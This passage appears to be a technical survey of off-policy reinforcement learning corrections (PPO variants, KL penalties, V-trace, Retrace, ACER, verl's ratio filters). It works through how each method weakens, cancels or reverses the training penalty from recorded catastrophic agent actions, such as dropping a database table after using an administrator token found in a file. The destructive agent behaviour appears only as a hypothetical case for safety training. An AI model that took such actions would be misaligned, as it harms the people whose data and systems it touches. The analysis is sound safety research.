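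The difference between a tiny push and no push depends partly on the optimizer. Hilton and colleagues used Adam, and Zhang and colleagues used a close variant of it. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so the size of an update depends little on the size of the gradient. If a batch contained only recorded drops, Adam would enlarge the push of 0.00002 to a normal step, but it couldn't enlarge a gradient of exactly zero. Recordings usually share batches with ordinary examples, though, and the ordinary examples' much larger gradients set the scale, so the push stays tiny.

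### Variants that reward the catastrophic action

Wang and colleagues found that PPO's limit on updates sometimes fails, and researchers have strengthened it by pulling the policy back towards the anchor. This is reasonable when the anchor is a recent copy of the agent, but if the anchor is a careless model, it pulls the agent towards deleting the table.

Wang and colleagues call one such change a rollback. For a negative advantage and a ratio below 1 − ε, it replaces PPO's constant with

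( −α × r + (1 + α)(1 − ε) ) × A

where α is a positive number that sets the strength. The slope of this expression in r is −α × A. With an advantage of −10, the slope is +10α, so gradient ascent raises the ratio and makes the drop more likely.

The reversed push on the drop logit is α × 10 × 0.000002, or 0.00002α. With α = 1, it is the same size as the correct penalty but has the opposite sign. The push grows with the probability of a drop. At the earlier learning rate of 0.1, that probability takes about 450,000 updates to rise from 1e-6 to 1e-5, and each further tenfold rise takes about a tenth as many updates as the one before. The push becomes a penalty again only when the ratio reaches 0.8, so training on the recordings drives the agent towards dropping the table 40% of the time.

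A penalty on KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, reverses the sign much faster. Schulman and colleagues also tested a version of PPO that drops the clipping and maximizes

r × A − β × KL[anchor, current policy]

with β setting the strength of the penalty. If the careless model μ is the anchor, the divergence is a constant minus the sum over actions of μ(a) log π(a). Reducing it is the same as supervised training on the careless model's recordings, drops included. The derivative of −KL with respect to the drop logit is μ(drop) − π(drop), or about 0.5. Any β above 0.00004 therefore outweighs the penalty of 0.00002 from a recorded drop.

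The policy settles where the pull towards the careless model balances the ordinary policy gradient. That happens when

−10 × p × (1 − p) + β × (0.5 − p) = 0

where p is the probability of a drop. Schulman and colleagues tried fixed values of β from 0.3 to 10. Those values would leave an agent trained on these recordings dropping the table between 1.5% and 29% of the time, although it started at one in a million.

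The paper's adaptive KL penalty would do worse. It doubles β after any round in which the divergence is more than 1.5 times its target. Here the divergence starts at about 6.2, and one of the paper's targets was 0.01, so β would keep doubling until the agent dropped the table more than 40% of the time.

Wang and colleagues' final algorithm applies the KL penalty only when the divergence exceeds a threshold and the objective has improved since the anchor. A recorded drop meets both conditions immediately, because its ratio of 0.000002 counts as a large improvement on a negative advantage.

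The direction of the KL penalty also matters. With β = 1, penalizing KL[current policy, careless model] leaves the agent with a drop probability of 4.5e-5, which is above the starting rate and the same as under the entropy bonus described earlier. Penalizing KL[careless model, current policy] with the same β leaves it at 4.8%.

Using a recent copy of the agent as the reference removes the pull towards the careless model, but the KL divergence then hardly restrains the penalty either. If unweighted recorded drops cut the probability from 1e-6 to 1e-100 in one round, the divergence from the old policy would be only about 0.0002. The smallest target that Schulman and colleagues tested was 0.003. A KL limit therefore lets the logit of a rare action fall almost indefinitely, while ratio clipping stops the fall once the action has lost a fifth of its probability.

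### Moving or softening the clip range

Queeney and colleagues wanted PPO to reuse data from the agent's last several policies. They kept the old policy in the denominator but moved the centre of the clip range from 1 to the ratio at the start of the round. For a recorded drop, the starting ratio is 0.000002, so the range runs from just above −0.2 to just above 0.2. Because a ratio can't be negative, it can't fall below the lower limit, so clipping never removes the penalty.

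But the gradient is still r × A × ∇log π, and r is still 0.000002, so GePPO, the method from Queeney and colleagues, gives the same tiny push as decoupled PPO. They built it for data from recent versions of the same agent, where ratios are closer to 1 and multiplying by r does little harm.

Replacing the sharp limit with a smooth curve has a similar result. Chen, Diao and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Sufficiency of Off-Policyness and Soft Clipping* that PPO misses better policies because clipping discards the gradient outside its range, including for negative advantages with ratios below 1 − ε. They pass the ratio through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, so the slope never becomes exactly zero. But their gradient still contains the factor r, because it includes the gradient of the ratio. With the setting that matches on-policy learning at a ratio of 1, a recorded drop gets about 42% of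 the correctly weighted push, or roughly −0.000008.

### Keeping a gradient for clipped negatives

To get a useful penalty from a recorded drop, the factor r has to go. Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-Reasoner*, do this with gradient-preserving clipping policy optimization (GPPO), which they used to train an 8-billion-parameter model for mathematics and programming. GPPO keeps PPO's numerical values but changes how the software differentiates them. In place of the constant 1 − ε, it uses

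(1 − ε) × r / stopgrad(r)

During differentiation, the software treats whatever is inside stopgrad as a constant. The fraction always equals 1, so the objective has the same value as before. Its gradient is (1 − ε) × ∇r / r. Since ∇r = r × ∇log π, the ratio cancels and the gradient simplifies to (1 − ε) × ∇log π.

With the careless model as the anchor, each recorded drop pushes on the drop logit with a strength of 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is 400,000 times the correctly weighted push. The factor stays at 0.8 no matter how rare the drop becomes, so GPPO has the danger that *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes for any fixed minimum weight.

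Su and colleagues call the problem they address "delayed convergence of negative samples". When clipping discards the gradient from a bad answer, the model has to produce similar bad answers again before training can correct it further. This only delays the correction of a model's own frequent mistakes, because they soon recur and the refreshed anchor restores their penalty. The problem is much more serious for a recorded catastrophe, because the model will probably never produce one itself, and a refresh doesn't restore the penalty when the recording model is the anchor.

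The evidence is weaker than the argument. Su and colleagues trained from an earlier checkpoint with GPPO, with GRPO using a raised upper clip limit, and with CISPO, which also keeps gradients for clipped tokens. GPPO scored higher than the other two on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench V5, a programming benchmark. Gradient sizes stayed similar across the three methods, mostly between 0.05 and 0.08, so the additional gradients didn't make training visibly less stable.

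But GPPO also keeps gradients for good answers whose ratio exceeds the upper limit, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. The negative examples were the model's own recent failures, so the experiment didn't test a fixed gradient weight of 0.8 on another model's action when the ratio is near zero.

*CE-GPPO* (2025), a follow-up, scales the retained gradients with a separate adjustable coefficient for each end of the clip range. Setting both to zero recovers PPO. Strengthening the gradients of unlikely tokens with negative advantages speeds up convergence but reduces entropy. A trainer could use a small coefficient to get a modest penalty from recorded drops, though a fixed coefficient doesn't shrink as the action becomes rarer.

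### Caps on large ratios

Several other changes to PPO address the opposite problem, negative examples whose ratio is too large. PPO doesn't cap the ratio when the advantage is negative, so an action that has become much more likely than it was under the anchor can produce an enormous penalty. *AsyncWebRL* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, adds a second limit called dual clipping. When the advantage A is negative, the objective can't fall below c × A, where c is a constant greater than 1.

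Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, use a tighter limit, clipping the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2 before multiplying it by the advantage, whatever the advantage's sign. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way on mathematics averaged 38.3% accuracy on three competition benchmarks, compared with 34.5% for ordinary GRPO. The strongest alternative averaged 36.5%, which wasn't significantly different from their result. Capping the large ratios on negative examples accounted for most of the improvement over GRPO in the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts.

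A recorded drop with a ratio of 0.000002 gets zero gradient under PPO, and dual clipping doesn't change that. Neither does Liu and Chen's rule, which matches PPO when the advantage is negative and the ratio is low.

Wang and colleagues had already tried PPO's clipping without the outer minimum, the formula that Liu and Chen use. It performed extremely badly on their benchmark tasks, because an action whose probability has moved far in the wrong direction loses the gradient that would correct it. The two results may differ because large ratios were rare in Liu and Chen's training, where only about 0.2% of tokens had a ratio above 1.2. Wang and colleagues saw much larger ratios on most tasks.

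For catastrophic actions, that loss of gradient is a serious defect. In the earlier case of the cautious checkpoint's recordings, the current policy has drifted and the ratio for a drop is 10,000. Ordinary PPO would still apply the oversized penalty. With dual clipping and c = 3, the value Liu and Chen used in their comparison, the objective stays at about −30 and the gradient is zero. Their own rule also gives a zero gradient. The agent has become 10,000 times more likely to delete the table, but the recorded deletion no longer affects its policy. Capping the gradient's weight instead of flattening the objective would keep a penalty of limited size.

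## Truncated importance weights and V-trace

Truncation puts a cap on the importance weight. With a cap of W, a recorded action gets the weight

w = min(W, π(a)/μ(a))

and its gradient is w × A × ∇log π(a). Dual clipping removes the gradient of a negative example whose ratio is too large, whereas truncation keeps the gradient and limits its weight to W.

For the cautious checkpoint, the current policy has drifted to dropping the table 1% of the time, and a recorded drop has a ratio of 10,000. With a cap of 1, that recording lowers the drop logit by about 1 instead of nearly 10,000. The average squared weight falls from about 101 to 0.98, so no single recording can dominate a batch.

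The cap provides this stability but introduces bias. Drops still make up only one in a million of the checkpoint's decisions, and without their large weights the average push on the drop logit is about −0.00001. The correct push is about −0.1, so the cap removes 99.99% of it.

The cap does not change the penalty on drops in the careless model's recordings, because the ratio for a drop is 0.000002, far below any cap in normal use. A cap of 1 only lowers the weight on recorded archives from 2 to 1. A lower cap would reduce that weight further, but the two weights would become equal only when the cap reached 0.000002, where both gradients would be almost zero.

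### V-trace's value target and policy gradient

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) introduced V-trace, a widely used algorithm with truncated importance weights, in *IMPALA*. They trained game-playing agents on many machines at once, so the data came from copies of the policy that were a few updates old.

V-trace trains two things together. The actor is the policy. The critic is a function V(x) that estimates the total future reward from state x, and it provides the baseline for calculating advantages. For a recorded sequence of states x, actions a and rewards r, V-trace moves the critic's estimate for state x_s towards the target

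v_s = V(x_s) + Σ γ^(t−s) × (c_s × … × c_(t−1)) × w_t × (r_t + γV(x_(t+1)) − V(x_t))

The sum runs over the steps t from s onwards, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The last bracket is the critic's error at step t, which is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, minus the estimated value of the current one. Two truncated weights control how much of that error reaches state x_s:

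- w_t = min(W, ratio at step t) scales the error where it occurs.
- c_t = min(C, ratio at step t) scales errors from later steps as they pass back through step t. Multiplying these factors together gives the trace.

The cap W determines which policy the critic learns to evaluate, and C affects only how quickly the critic converges. Espeholt and colleagues tried 1, 10 and 100 for W and found that 1 worked best.

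The actor's update for the action at step s is

w_s × (r_s + γv_(s+1) − V(x_s)) × ∇log π(a_s)

For a recorded drop, the bracket is about −10 and w_s is 0.000002, so the push is −0.00002, the same as without a cap.

V-trace did well on the problem it was designed for, the mismatch between policies. On five tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of simulated 3D environments, Espeholt and colleagues compared it with training that ignored the mismatch. When they filled half of each batch with older recordings, V-trace's score rose and the uncorrected method's fell on all five tasks. These are average game scores, which a one-in-a-million action would hardly change.

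One of the methods that IMPALA compares with V-trace is better suited to negative examples. It omits the importance ratio and adds 1e-6 to the action's probability before taking the logarithm, which avoids numerical problems. The gradient of log(π + 1e-6) is π/(π + 1e-6) times the gradient of log π, so an action with probability 1e-6 keeps half of its unweighted gradient, and one with probability 1e-8 keeps about 1%. This method scored far below V-trace, but it omitted the correction on all the data, so the result is weak evidence about omitting it only on verified catastrophes.

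### The policy that V-trace evaluates

Truncation changes what the critic learns. Espeholt and colleagues derive the result in three steps, shown here for one state:

1. The critic stops changing when its average weighted error is zero, so Σ μ(a) × min(W, π(a)/μ(a)) × error(a) = 0.
2. Multiplying through by μ(a) turns the first two factors into min(Wμ(a), π(a)).
3. Dividing by the sum of these terms over all actions gives a set of probabilities, π_W(a) = min(Wμ(a), π(a)) / Σ min(Wμ(b), π(b)).

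The average error under π_W is therefore zero, so the critic has learned the value of π_W instead of π. For the careless model and a cap of 1, the term for drop is min(0.5, 0.000001) = 0.000001 and the term for archive is min(0.5, 0.999999) = 0.5. Dividing by their sum gives drop a probability of 0.000002, twice its probability under the model.

The table extends the calculation to other sources of recordings.

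| Source of recordings | Source's drop probability | Current policy's drop probability | Drop probability V-trace evaluates | Correct value of the state | Value V-trace learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless model | 0.5 | 1e-6 | 2e-6 | −0.00001 | −0.00002 |
| Red team | 0.99 | 1e-6 | 1e-4 | −0.00001 | −0.001 |
| Red team | 0.999999 | 1e-6 | 0.5 | −0.00001 | −5 |
| Cautious checkpoint | 1e-6 | 0.01 | 1e-6 | −0.1 | −0.00001 |

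The error is harmless for the careless model, because the advantage of a drop is still about −10. It matters more when the red team drops the table in all but one of a million attempts. The critic then values the state at −5, so a recorded drop appears only half as bad as it is. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan, 2019) uses a similar mirrored pair of policies to show that the bias remains even with unlimited data. In practice the critic would approach −5 very slowly, because its average weight is only 0.000002. With a learning rate of 0.1, an average update would close one five-millionth of the gap.

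The cautious checkpoint produces the more dangerous error, because the current policy now drops the table 1% of the time but the critic values the state as if the policy still did so only once in a million times.

### Damage that appears two steps later

So far, the harm has come right after the drop. Suppose instead that the agent only schedules the drop, and the table disappears two steps later. The recording below comes from the careless model. Only the scheduling step is unlikely under the current policy, and every other step has a ratio of 1. The critic starts at 0 everywhere, both caps are 1, and there is no discounting.

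| Step | Recorded action | Ratio | Reward | V-trace target for the state before the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use an administrator token found in a file | 1 | 0 | −0.00002 |
| 2 | Schedule the drop | 0.000002 | 0 | −0.00002 |
| 3 | Write a summary | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| 4 | Close the ticket, after which the drop runs | 1 | −10 | −10 |

The loss of 10 passes back from step 4 to step 3 at full size. Between step 3 and step 2, the scheduling action's trace factor multiplies it by 0.000002, leaving only −0.00002. Step 1 gets no more than that. Further passes through the recording don't help, because once the critic has learned that the state after scheduling is worth −10, the error appears at step 2, where w_2 multiplies it by the same 0.000002.

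The critic therefore learns that the state is very bad once the drop is scheduled, but it learns almost nothing about the earlier states. Its estimates are nearly right for the current policy, which almost never schedules a drop. But as a result, V-trace barely penalizes using the administrator token, the action that enables the drop. That action gets a push of −0.00002, although the current policy uses the token as often as the careless model does and could easily unlearn the habit.

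*Efficient Off-Policy Learning for High-Dimensional Action Spaces* (Otto, Becker and colleagues, 2024) explains that when the ratio is small, V-trace's target stays close to the critic's existing estimate, so the critic hardly learns from that recording. The paper notes that V-trace was meant for slightly stale data. Its alternative multiplies the critic's whole loss by the ratio instead of using the ratio in the target. On simulated robots with many joints, this was more stable than V-trace and reached better final performance. It wouldn't help the critic learn from the recorded drop, though, because a loss multiplied by 0.000002 also has almost no gradient.

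### A critic over actions

A critic can instead estimate Q(x, a), the expected future reward after taking action a in state x. Such a critic can learn that dropping the table is terrible even if the policy never does it, because Q(x, drop) is conditioned on taking that action.

Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the Retrace algorithm for training a critic of this kind. It changes the estimate for a recorded action at step t by

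ΔQ(x_t, a_t) = Σ γ^(s−t) × (c_(t+1) × … × c_s) × error_s

where the sum runs over steps s from t onwards, and c_s is the ratio at step s, capped at 1 and multiplied by a constant λ between 0 and 1. The product of trace factors starts at step t+1, so the ratio of the recorded action itself never enters. In the example, with λ = 1, the factors after the scheduling step are all 1 and the estimate for scheduling the drop moves by the full −10. The administrator token still gets only −0.00002, because the loss has to pass through the scheduling step to reach it.

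Unlikely steps after the catastrophic action also weaken the signal. If the current policy is only 1% as likely as the careless model to write a summary without first checking the schedule, step 3 has a ratio of 0.01, and this recording contributes only −0.1 to the estimate for scheduling the drop.

Munos and colleagues prove that Retrace's average update converges to the correct Q for any behaviour policy if the problem is small enough to store a value for every state and action. *The Reactor* (2017), which describes an Atari agent trained with Retrace, adds that the estimates converge to the best achievable values if the policy becomes increasingly greedy. An older method, Q(λ), sets every trace factor to λ regardless of the ratio, which would carry the damage back to the token, but it is guaranteed to converge only if the policies are close. For the careless model and a discount factor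 of 0.99, that guarantee would require λ to be below about 0.01, so the trace would still be short.

A good critic doesn't guarantee a strong penalty, because the actor also has to use its estimate. Wang, Bapst and colleagues (2016), in *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay*, combined a Retrace critic with a truncated policy gradient in an agent called ACER. Its update has two parts:

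- For the recorded action, it uses min(c, ratio) × (Retrace estimate − V) × ∇log π, where c is the cap.
- For actions drawn from the current policy, it adds a correction of (1 − c/ratio) × (Q − V) × ∇log π whenever the ratio exceeds c, and nothing otherwise.

The correction restores what truncation removes, so the total gradient is unbiased if the critic is accurate. The correction is nonzero only for ratios above the truncation threshold c, which was 10 in the Atari experiments. The ratios in the example are 0.000002 for drop and about 2 for archive, so the correction is zero for both.

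Lowering the cap c doesn't help. With c = 1, the correction applies to archive but still not to drop. With c = 0, the recorded action's own term disappears and the correction applies to every action, so the update relies entirely on the critic. The critic estimates −10 for drop, but averaging over the current policy's actions multiplies that estimate by drop's probability, 0.000001. The average push is therefore −0.00001, the same as for every other value of c.

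The correction was probably less important than the technique's name, "truncation with bias correction", suggests. In the ACER experiments, it made no difference on two simulated-robot tasks, a fish and a two-legged walker, but it helped a humanoid with 21 action dimensions learn to stand. In *P3O*, Fakoor, Chaudhari and Smola (2019) ran ACER on Atari with its published settings and found that the correction stayed at zero throughout training.

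### Mixing in on-policy data and rejecting distant recordings

Schmitt and colleagues wanted agents to learn from each other's recordings, which strained V-trace. They show that its average policy gradient is the ordinary one with each action's value Q(a) multiplied by

ω(a) = min(1, Wμ(a)/π(a))

For a drop recorded by the careless model, Wμ/π is 500,000, so ω is 1 and V-trace doesn't distort the penalty. The average push is the correct −0.00001, and its small size isn't due to truncation bias. For the cautious checkpoint, ω is 0.0001 and the penalty almost disappears.

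They also prove that V-trace can lead the policy to choose the wrong action. In their example, two actions are worth 2 and 5, the behaviour policy takes them 90% and 10% of the time, and the current policy takes each half the time. Truncation multiplies the values by 1 and 0.2, which distorts them to 2 and 1, so the gradient favours the worse action. But the proof leaves out the baseline. If the actor subtracts the value that V-trace's critic would learn for this state, which is 2.5, the gradient favours the better action again. The counterexample is therefore weaker evidence than the experiments against V-trace as people normally run it.

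Schmitt and colleagues propose two remedies and call the resulting agent LASER. The first is to mix on-policy data into every batch. In their example, the update favors the better action at the starting policy if more than a quarter of the data is on-policy. On DMLab-30, a suite of 30 DeepMind Lab tasks, one eighth on-policy data was enough for stable training, while performance fell significantly when all the data was recorded.

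How much this helps a negative example depends on how often the agent takes the catastrophic action:

- With the careless model's recordings, the average push stays at −0.00001 whatever the mixture, because both kinds of data give that push.
- With a red team that almost always drops the table, an on-policy share of one eighth moves the critic's final value from −5 to −0.00008. This restores the full advantage of −10, but the tiny weight remains.
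- When the current policy has drifted to a 1% drop rate, on-policy data is very useful. It contains real drops, and a one-eighth share contributes a push of about −0.012, over a thousand times more than the cautious checkpoint's truncated recordings.

Their second remedy rejects recordings state by state. It computes the KL divergence between the current policy and π_W, the policy that V-trace would evaluate, and ignores the recorded step if the result exceeds a threshold. For the careless model, the divergence is about 0.0000003, so the filter would keep the recording. For the red team that drops the table in all but one of a million attempts, it is 0.69, and any threshold below that would discard the recording. The pseudocode compares the current policy with the behaviour policy directly, which would give 0.69 for the careless model and 13.8 for the red team. A trainer who copied that version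 could lose both sets of negatives. Neither version uses the recorded action's own ratio, because Schmitt and colleagues wanted to avoid the bias that rejecting small ratios would add.

The remedies raised scores substantially. With shared recordings, LASER reached a median of 448% of human performance across 57 Atari games after 200 million steps, and a single agent with its own recordings reached 431%. An earlier agent that also used V-trace had reached 288%. Sharing recordings without the filter did worse than using no recordings, and raising the cap W didn't fix that. But the filter only removes recordings, so it can't increase the weight on a recorded drop.

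The original P3O algorithm combines an on-policy gradient with the capped weights and KL penalty described earlier. The strength of the penalty is one minus the effective sample size. P3O did best on 27 of 49 Atari games, compared with 13 for ACER and 9 for PPO. The off-policy data came from the agent's own recent past, and the effective sample size stayed around 0.85 for much of training.

With the careless model's recordings, the penalty strength starts at 0.5. The formula in the paper penalizes KL[behaviour policy, current policy], which pushes the drop logit up by 0.25, while the on-policy and recorded penalties together push it down by 0.00002. If the three terms have equal weight, the policy settles at a drop probability of about 1.2%. The paper also reports using the reverse divergence in practice because it is easier to estimate. That version doesn't help the negative example either,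 but it does much less harm at the start because it cancels about a third of the downward push instead of overwhelming it.

### An actor update without the factor of probability

What the critic learns about a rare action can reach the policy if the actor stops multiplying it by the action's probability. Khodadadian, Chen and Maguluri (2021), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm*, analyse an actor that does this. It uses the natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. For a softmax policy with one logit per action, the update is

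new π(a) ∝ π(a) × exp(βQ(a))

where β is the step size. Each logit moves by βQ(a), whatever the action's probability. With β = 0.1 and Q(drop) = −10, every update divides the probability of a drop by about 2.7. A tenfold reduction takes 2.3 updates, as with unweighted recordings.

The Q-trace critic uses two caps, like V-trace. The bias from truncation is at most proportional to the largest value of π(a) − Wμ(a) over all states and actions, or zero if that is negative. With the careless model, archive makes this bound positive when W = 1, and a cap of 2 removes the bias completely. Drop never contributes to it. This is the only method in this section that corrects for the difference between the policies and still lets a recorded catastrophe strongly push a policy that already avoids it. Unlike unweighted training, it doesn't depend on the mix of actions in the recordings once the critic is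 accurate, so it wouldn't learn to rename tables just because the recordings contain many renames.

It has two serious limitations. First, the push never fades, so a hundred updates would take the probability from 1e-6 to about 4e-50, and a neural network would face the same risk of damage as with unweighted negatives. Second, the convergence guarantee requires a separate stored value for every state and action, and a behaviour policy that sometimes takes every action, which rules out a red team that always drops the table. An agent that writes commands as strings of tokens has far too many possible actions to store a value for each, and a neural critic would have to estimate values for commands that appear in no recording. Otto and colleagues say they use a critic over states alone because Q is hard to learn over large action spaces, but that kind of critic can't single out the drop.

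## Per-token ratios, sequence products and rejection filters in language-model training

So far the drop has been a single action with a ratio of 0.000002. But a language model writes the drop as a string of tokens, each with its own probability under the current and behaviour policies, and so its own ratio. Depending on how they combine these ratios, some training methods silence the whole recording, while others penalize its harmless tokens but not its harmful ones.

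### One tool call in thirty tokens

Suppose the tool call that deletes the table is 30 tokens long. Tokens 11 to 13 spell out the destructive command, and the other 27 are the tool's name, the table's name, brackets and the like. The careless model gives each of the three decisive tokens a probability of 79.4% and the current policy gives each 1%, so each has a ratio of 0.0126. The two models give the other 27 tokens equal probabilities, so their ratios are 1. The product of all 30 ratios is 0.0126 cubed, or 0.000002, as before. The current policy's probability of 1e-6 is now the probability of the three decisive tokens, given the tokens before them.

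Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, point out that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. In this example the advantage is −10 for all 30 tokens, so only the ratios distinguish them. The harmless tokens are the ones on which the two models agree, and their ratios are near 1.

A critic that estimated a separate advantage for each token would assign blame very differently. After token 11, the agent writes the next two decisive tokens only once in 10,000 tries, so it would usually recover. The advantages of tokens 11, 12 and 13 are therefore about −0.001, −0.1 and −9.9, and the shared tokens have an advantage of zero.

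A method that weights the whole sequence by the product of its per-token ratios multiplies the gradient of all 30 tokens by 0.000002. Each decisive token gets a push of about −0.00002, so the recording has almost no effect on any token.

GRPO instead clips each token separately, against the policy that generated the data. With the careless model as the anchor, the three decisive tokens have ratios below 0.8 and a negative advantage, so their gradient is zero. The 27 shared tokens have a ratio of 1 and receive the full gradient. Training on the recording therefore penalizes every part of the tool call except the deletion.

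The harm this does depends on how likely the policy is to write the shared token. Suppose token 2 selects the database tool, and both models choose it half the time. The push on its logit is −10 × 0.5 = −5. At a learning rate of 0.1, one recorded drop lowers the agent's use of the database tool from 50% to 27%. With smaller steps, clipping would stop the fall at about 40%. Either way, the agent learns to avoid a tool it also needs for archiving. Shared tokens that the policy writes almost every time, such as a closing bracket, hardly change, because the factor 1 − π is close to zero.

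Recorded archives can cancel this effect. If the trainer measures advantage against the recordings' average reward of −5, the opening tokens of an archive get an advantage of +5 and those of a drop get −5. This cancellation doesn't happen in a batch that contains only drops.

Tokens after the command occur only after the agent has begun a deletion, so archives can't balance them, and penalizing them does little to prevent the deletion. If token 20 names the table, the penalty makes other names more likely, so an agent that did start a deletion might delete a different table.

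Per-token weights without hard clipping keep part of the penalty. Lei, Cheng and Tao's *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) ran CISPO with weights limited to between 0 and 5, which leaves small ratios unchanged. Each decisive token then gets a push of −10 × 0.0126 = −0.126, about 6,300 times the sequence-weighted push. With the careless model's recordings, making the drop ten times less likely takes about 90 updates instead of 4.5 million, because each decisive token only has to fall from 1% to 0.46%.

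But the shared tokens still have weights 79 times as large. Over the same 90 updates, use of the database tool would fall from 50% to below 1% if nothing else in training counteracted this. The gain also disappears when a single token determines the whole decision, because its ratio is then 0.000002 and its penalty is as small as under the sequence weight.

### Geometric means and the length of the transcript

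Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) uses the geometric mean of the ratios in a response, which is their product raised to the power 1/T for a response of T tokens. This mean is about 0.65 for the 30-token call. If the same three decisive tokens sit in a 200-token transcript whose other tokens are harmless and all have a ratio of 1, it rises to about 0.94, even though the deletion is identical.

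With PPO's lower limit of 0.8, the short call would get no gradient, while the long transcript would get 94% of the full weight, spread over all 200 tokens. The example would start to get a gradient at 59 tokens. GSPO's usual limits are much tighter. Lei and colleagues ran it with ε = 0.002, so a negative example needs a geometric mean of at least 0.998 to get a gradient, and this transcript would have to be about 6,600 tokens long to reach that. They report that responses from language models frequently exceed 10,000 tokens, so some transcripts would be long enough.

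These lengths assume perfect agreement on every other token. A transcript from another model would differ slightly at almost every token, and an average ratio of 0.99 per token keeps the geometric mean near 0.99 however long the transcript is. Greater length therefore keeps a negative example from being rejected only if the current policy, or a near copy of it, could have written nearly all of the text.

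Dividing by length can also destabilize training. *VESPO* compares its sequence-level method with a version that normalizes by the number of tokens. The normalized version collapsed around step 350. The paper attributes this to long responses dominating each batch and encouraging still longer ones.

### verl's correction steps

*Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025) documents the steps verl applies when the data comes from a policy other than the one being trained. A trainer can weight each token separately or give the whole sequence one weight.

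verl starts by limiting the logarithm of the ratio to between −20 and 20, which prevents numerical overflow and keeps ratios between 2e-9 and 5e8. The drop's log-ratio is −13.1, so nothing changes. Strictly speaking, this limit is a floor, but 2e-9 is a thousandth of a weight that is already too small to matter.

The weights are then capped, at 2 by default. There is deliberately no lower limit, because raising small weights would introduce bias. The decisive tokens therefore keep weights of 0.0126 with per-token ratios, and the whole call keeps a weight of 0.000002 with a sequence product.

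IcePop replaces the cap with a band, such as 0.5 to 5, and sets any weight outside it to zero. With token weights, the three decisive tokens lose their gradient and the 27 shared tokens keep theirs, as under GRPO's clipping. With a sequence weight, the whole example loses its gradient. The band applies regardless of the advantage's sign, so it also removes recorded good actions with small ratios.

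In verl, rejection masks are separate from the importance weights and remove tokens or whole sequences from the loss. They are off by default. If a trainer turns on a ratio filter and sets only an upper limit, verl uses its reciprocal as the lower limit. An upper limit of 2 therefore also removes tokens or sequences with ratios below 0.5.

The filters test different statistics. Besides the ratio r, verl offers K2, which is half the square of log r, and K3, which is r − 1 − log r. Both are zero when the two policies agree. For each decisive token, K2 is 9.6 and K3 is 3.4. The limits in the table come from verl's documentation.

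| Statistic | Limits | 30-token call | 200-token transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of each token | 0.5 to 2 | 0.0126 on three tokens | 0.0126 on three tokens | removes only the decisive tokens |
| Product of ratios | 0.5 to 2 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | removes the example |
| Geometric mean | 0.999 to 1.001 | 0.65 | 0.94 | removes the example |
| Mean K3 | at most 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.05 | removes the example |
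| Largest K2 | at most 2.5 | 9.6 | 9.6 | removes the example |
| Mean K2 | at most 2 | 0.96 | 0.14 | keeps the example |

Only the mean K2 filter keeps the drop, because averaging three large values with many zeros gives a small result. If the trainer then uses no weights and a fresh copy of the current policy as anchor, the decisive tokens get the full push of −10. In bypass mode, PPO's clipping would still give them zero gradient.

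The geometric filter would accept this example only if the transcript were about 13,100 tokens long. Li recommends that filter for long responses because of what he calls the length trap. If each token has a ratio of 1.1, the product is 2.6 after 10 tokens and 13,780 after 100, so a filter on the product would discard long answers that are no worse than short ones. He suggests filtering on the product for the most severe mismatches, particularly when the data may contain garbage or adversarial samples. A red team's recordings are adversarial by design, so a trainer who followed this advice would remove them.

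Batch normalization, also off by default, divides every weight by the batch's average. With token weights and a batch containing only the 30-token call, the average is 0.90, so the weight on the decisive tokens rises only from 0.0126 to 0.0140. Sequence weights can change much more. If a batch contains only recorded drops, every weight is 0.000002 and so is the average, so every normalized weight becomes 1 and the full penalty returns on shared and decisive tokens alike. If the same drops share a batch with a thousand ordinary runs, the average stays close to 1 and the penalty nearly vanishes again. The strength of the penalty therefore depends on how the trainer groups the data.

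Li also warns that many implementations use the current policy as the anchor without correcting for the source of the data, which he identifies as a cause of training collapse. For a recorded drop, however, this error preserves the penalty, so a team that switches on the correction could lose the effect of its negative examples even though its data stayed the same.

### The per-token veto

An earlier version of verl had another filter, a veto described in *Rollout Importance Sampling* (11 October 2025). It rejected a whole sequence if any token's ratio fell below a threshold, 1e-4 by default. The veto was meant to catch what the guide calls catastrophic outliers, meaning extreme ratios rather than harmful actions.

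The 30-token call passes the veto because the veto checks each token's ratio rather than the product, and the smallest ratio is 0.0126. If one token carried the whole decision, its ratio of 0.000002 would fail and the sequence would be rejected. Whether a negative example survives therefore depends on how the tokenizer and the command's wording split the decision across tokens. When the veto rejects too many sequences, the guide suggests relaxing the threshold to 1e-3, but by the guide's own rule this would reject more sequences, because more ratios fall below a higher threshold.

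The guide dated 30 October no longer lists the veto among its settings. Its closest equivalent is the filter on the largest K2, which is much stricter. A limit of 2.5 rejects any sequence containing a token with a ratio below 0.107, about a thousand times the veto's threshold. Trainers have to turn this filter on, and those who do lose the 30-token call that the veto would have kept.

### Weights proposed in 2026

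Several papers from 2026 replace the token ratio with a different weight. The table gives the weight each method puts on each position of the 30-token call, with the careless model as the behaviour policy. It leaves out the division by response length that several of the methods also apply.

| Method | Tokens 1–10 | Token 11 | Token 12 | Token 13 | Tokens 14–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prefix ratio | 1 | 0.0126 | 0.00016 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
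| CTPO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MinPRO | 1 | 0.0126 | 0.00016 | 0.00016 | 0.0126 |
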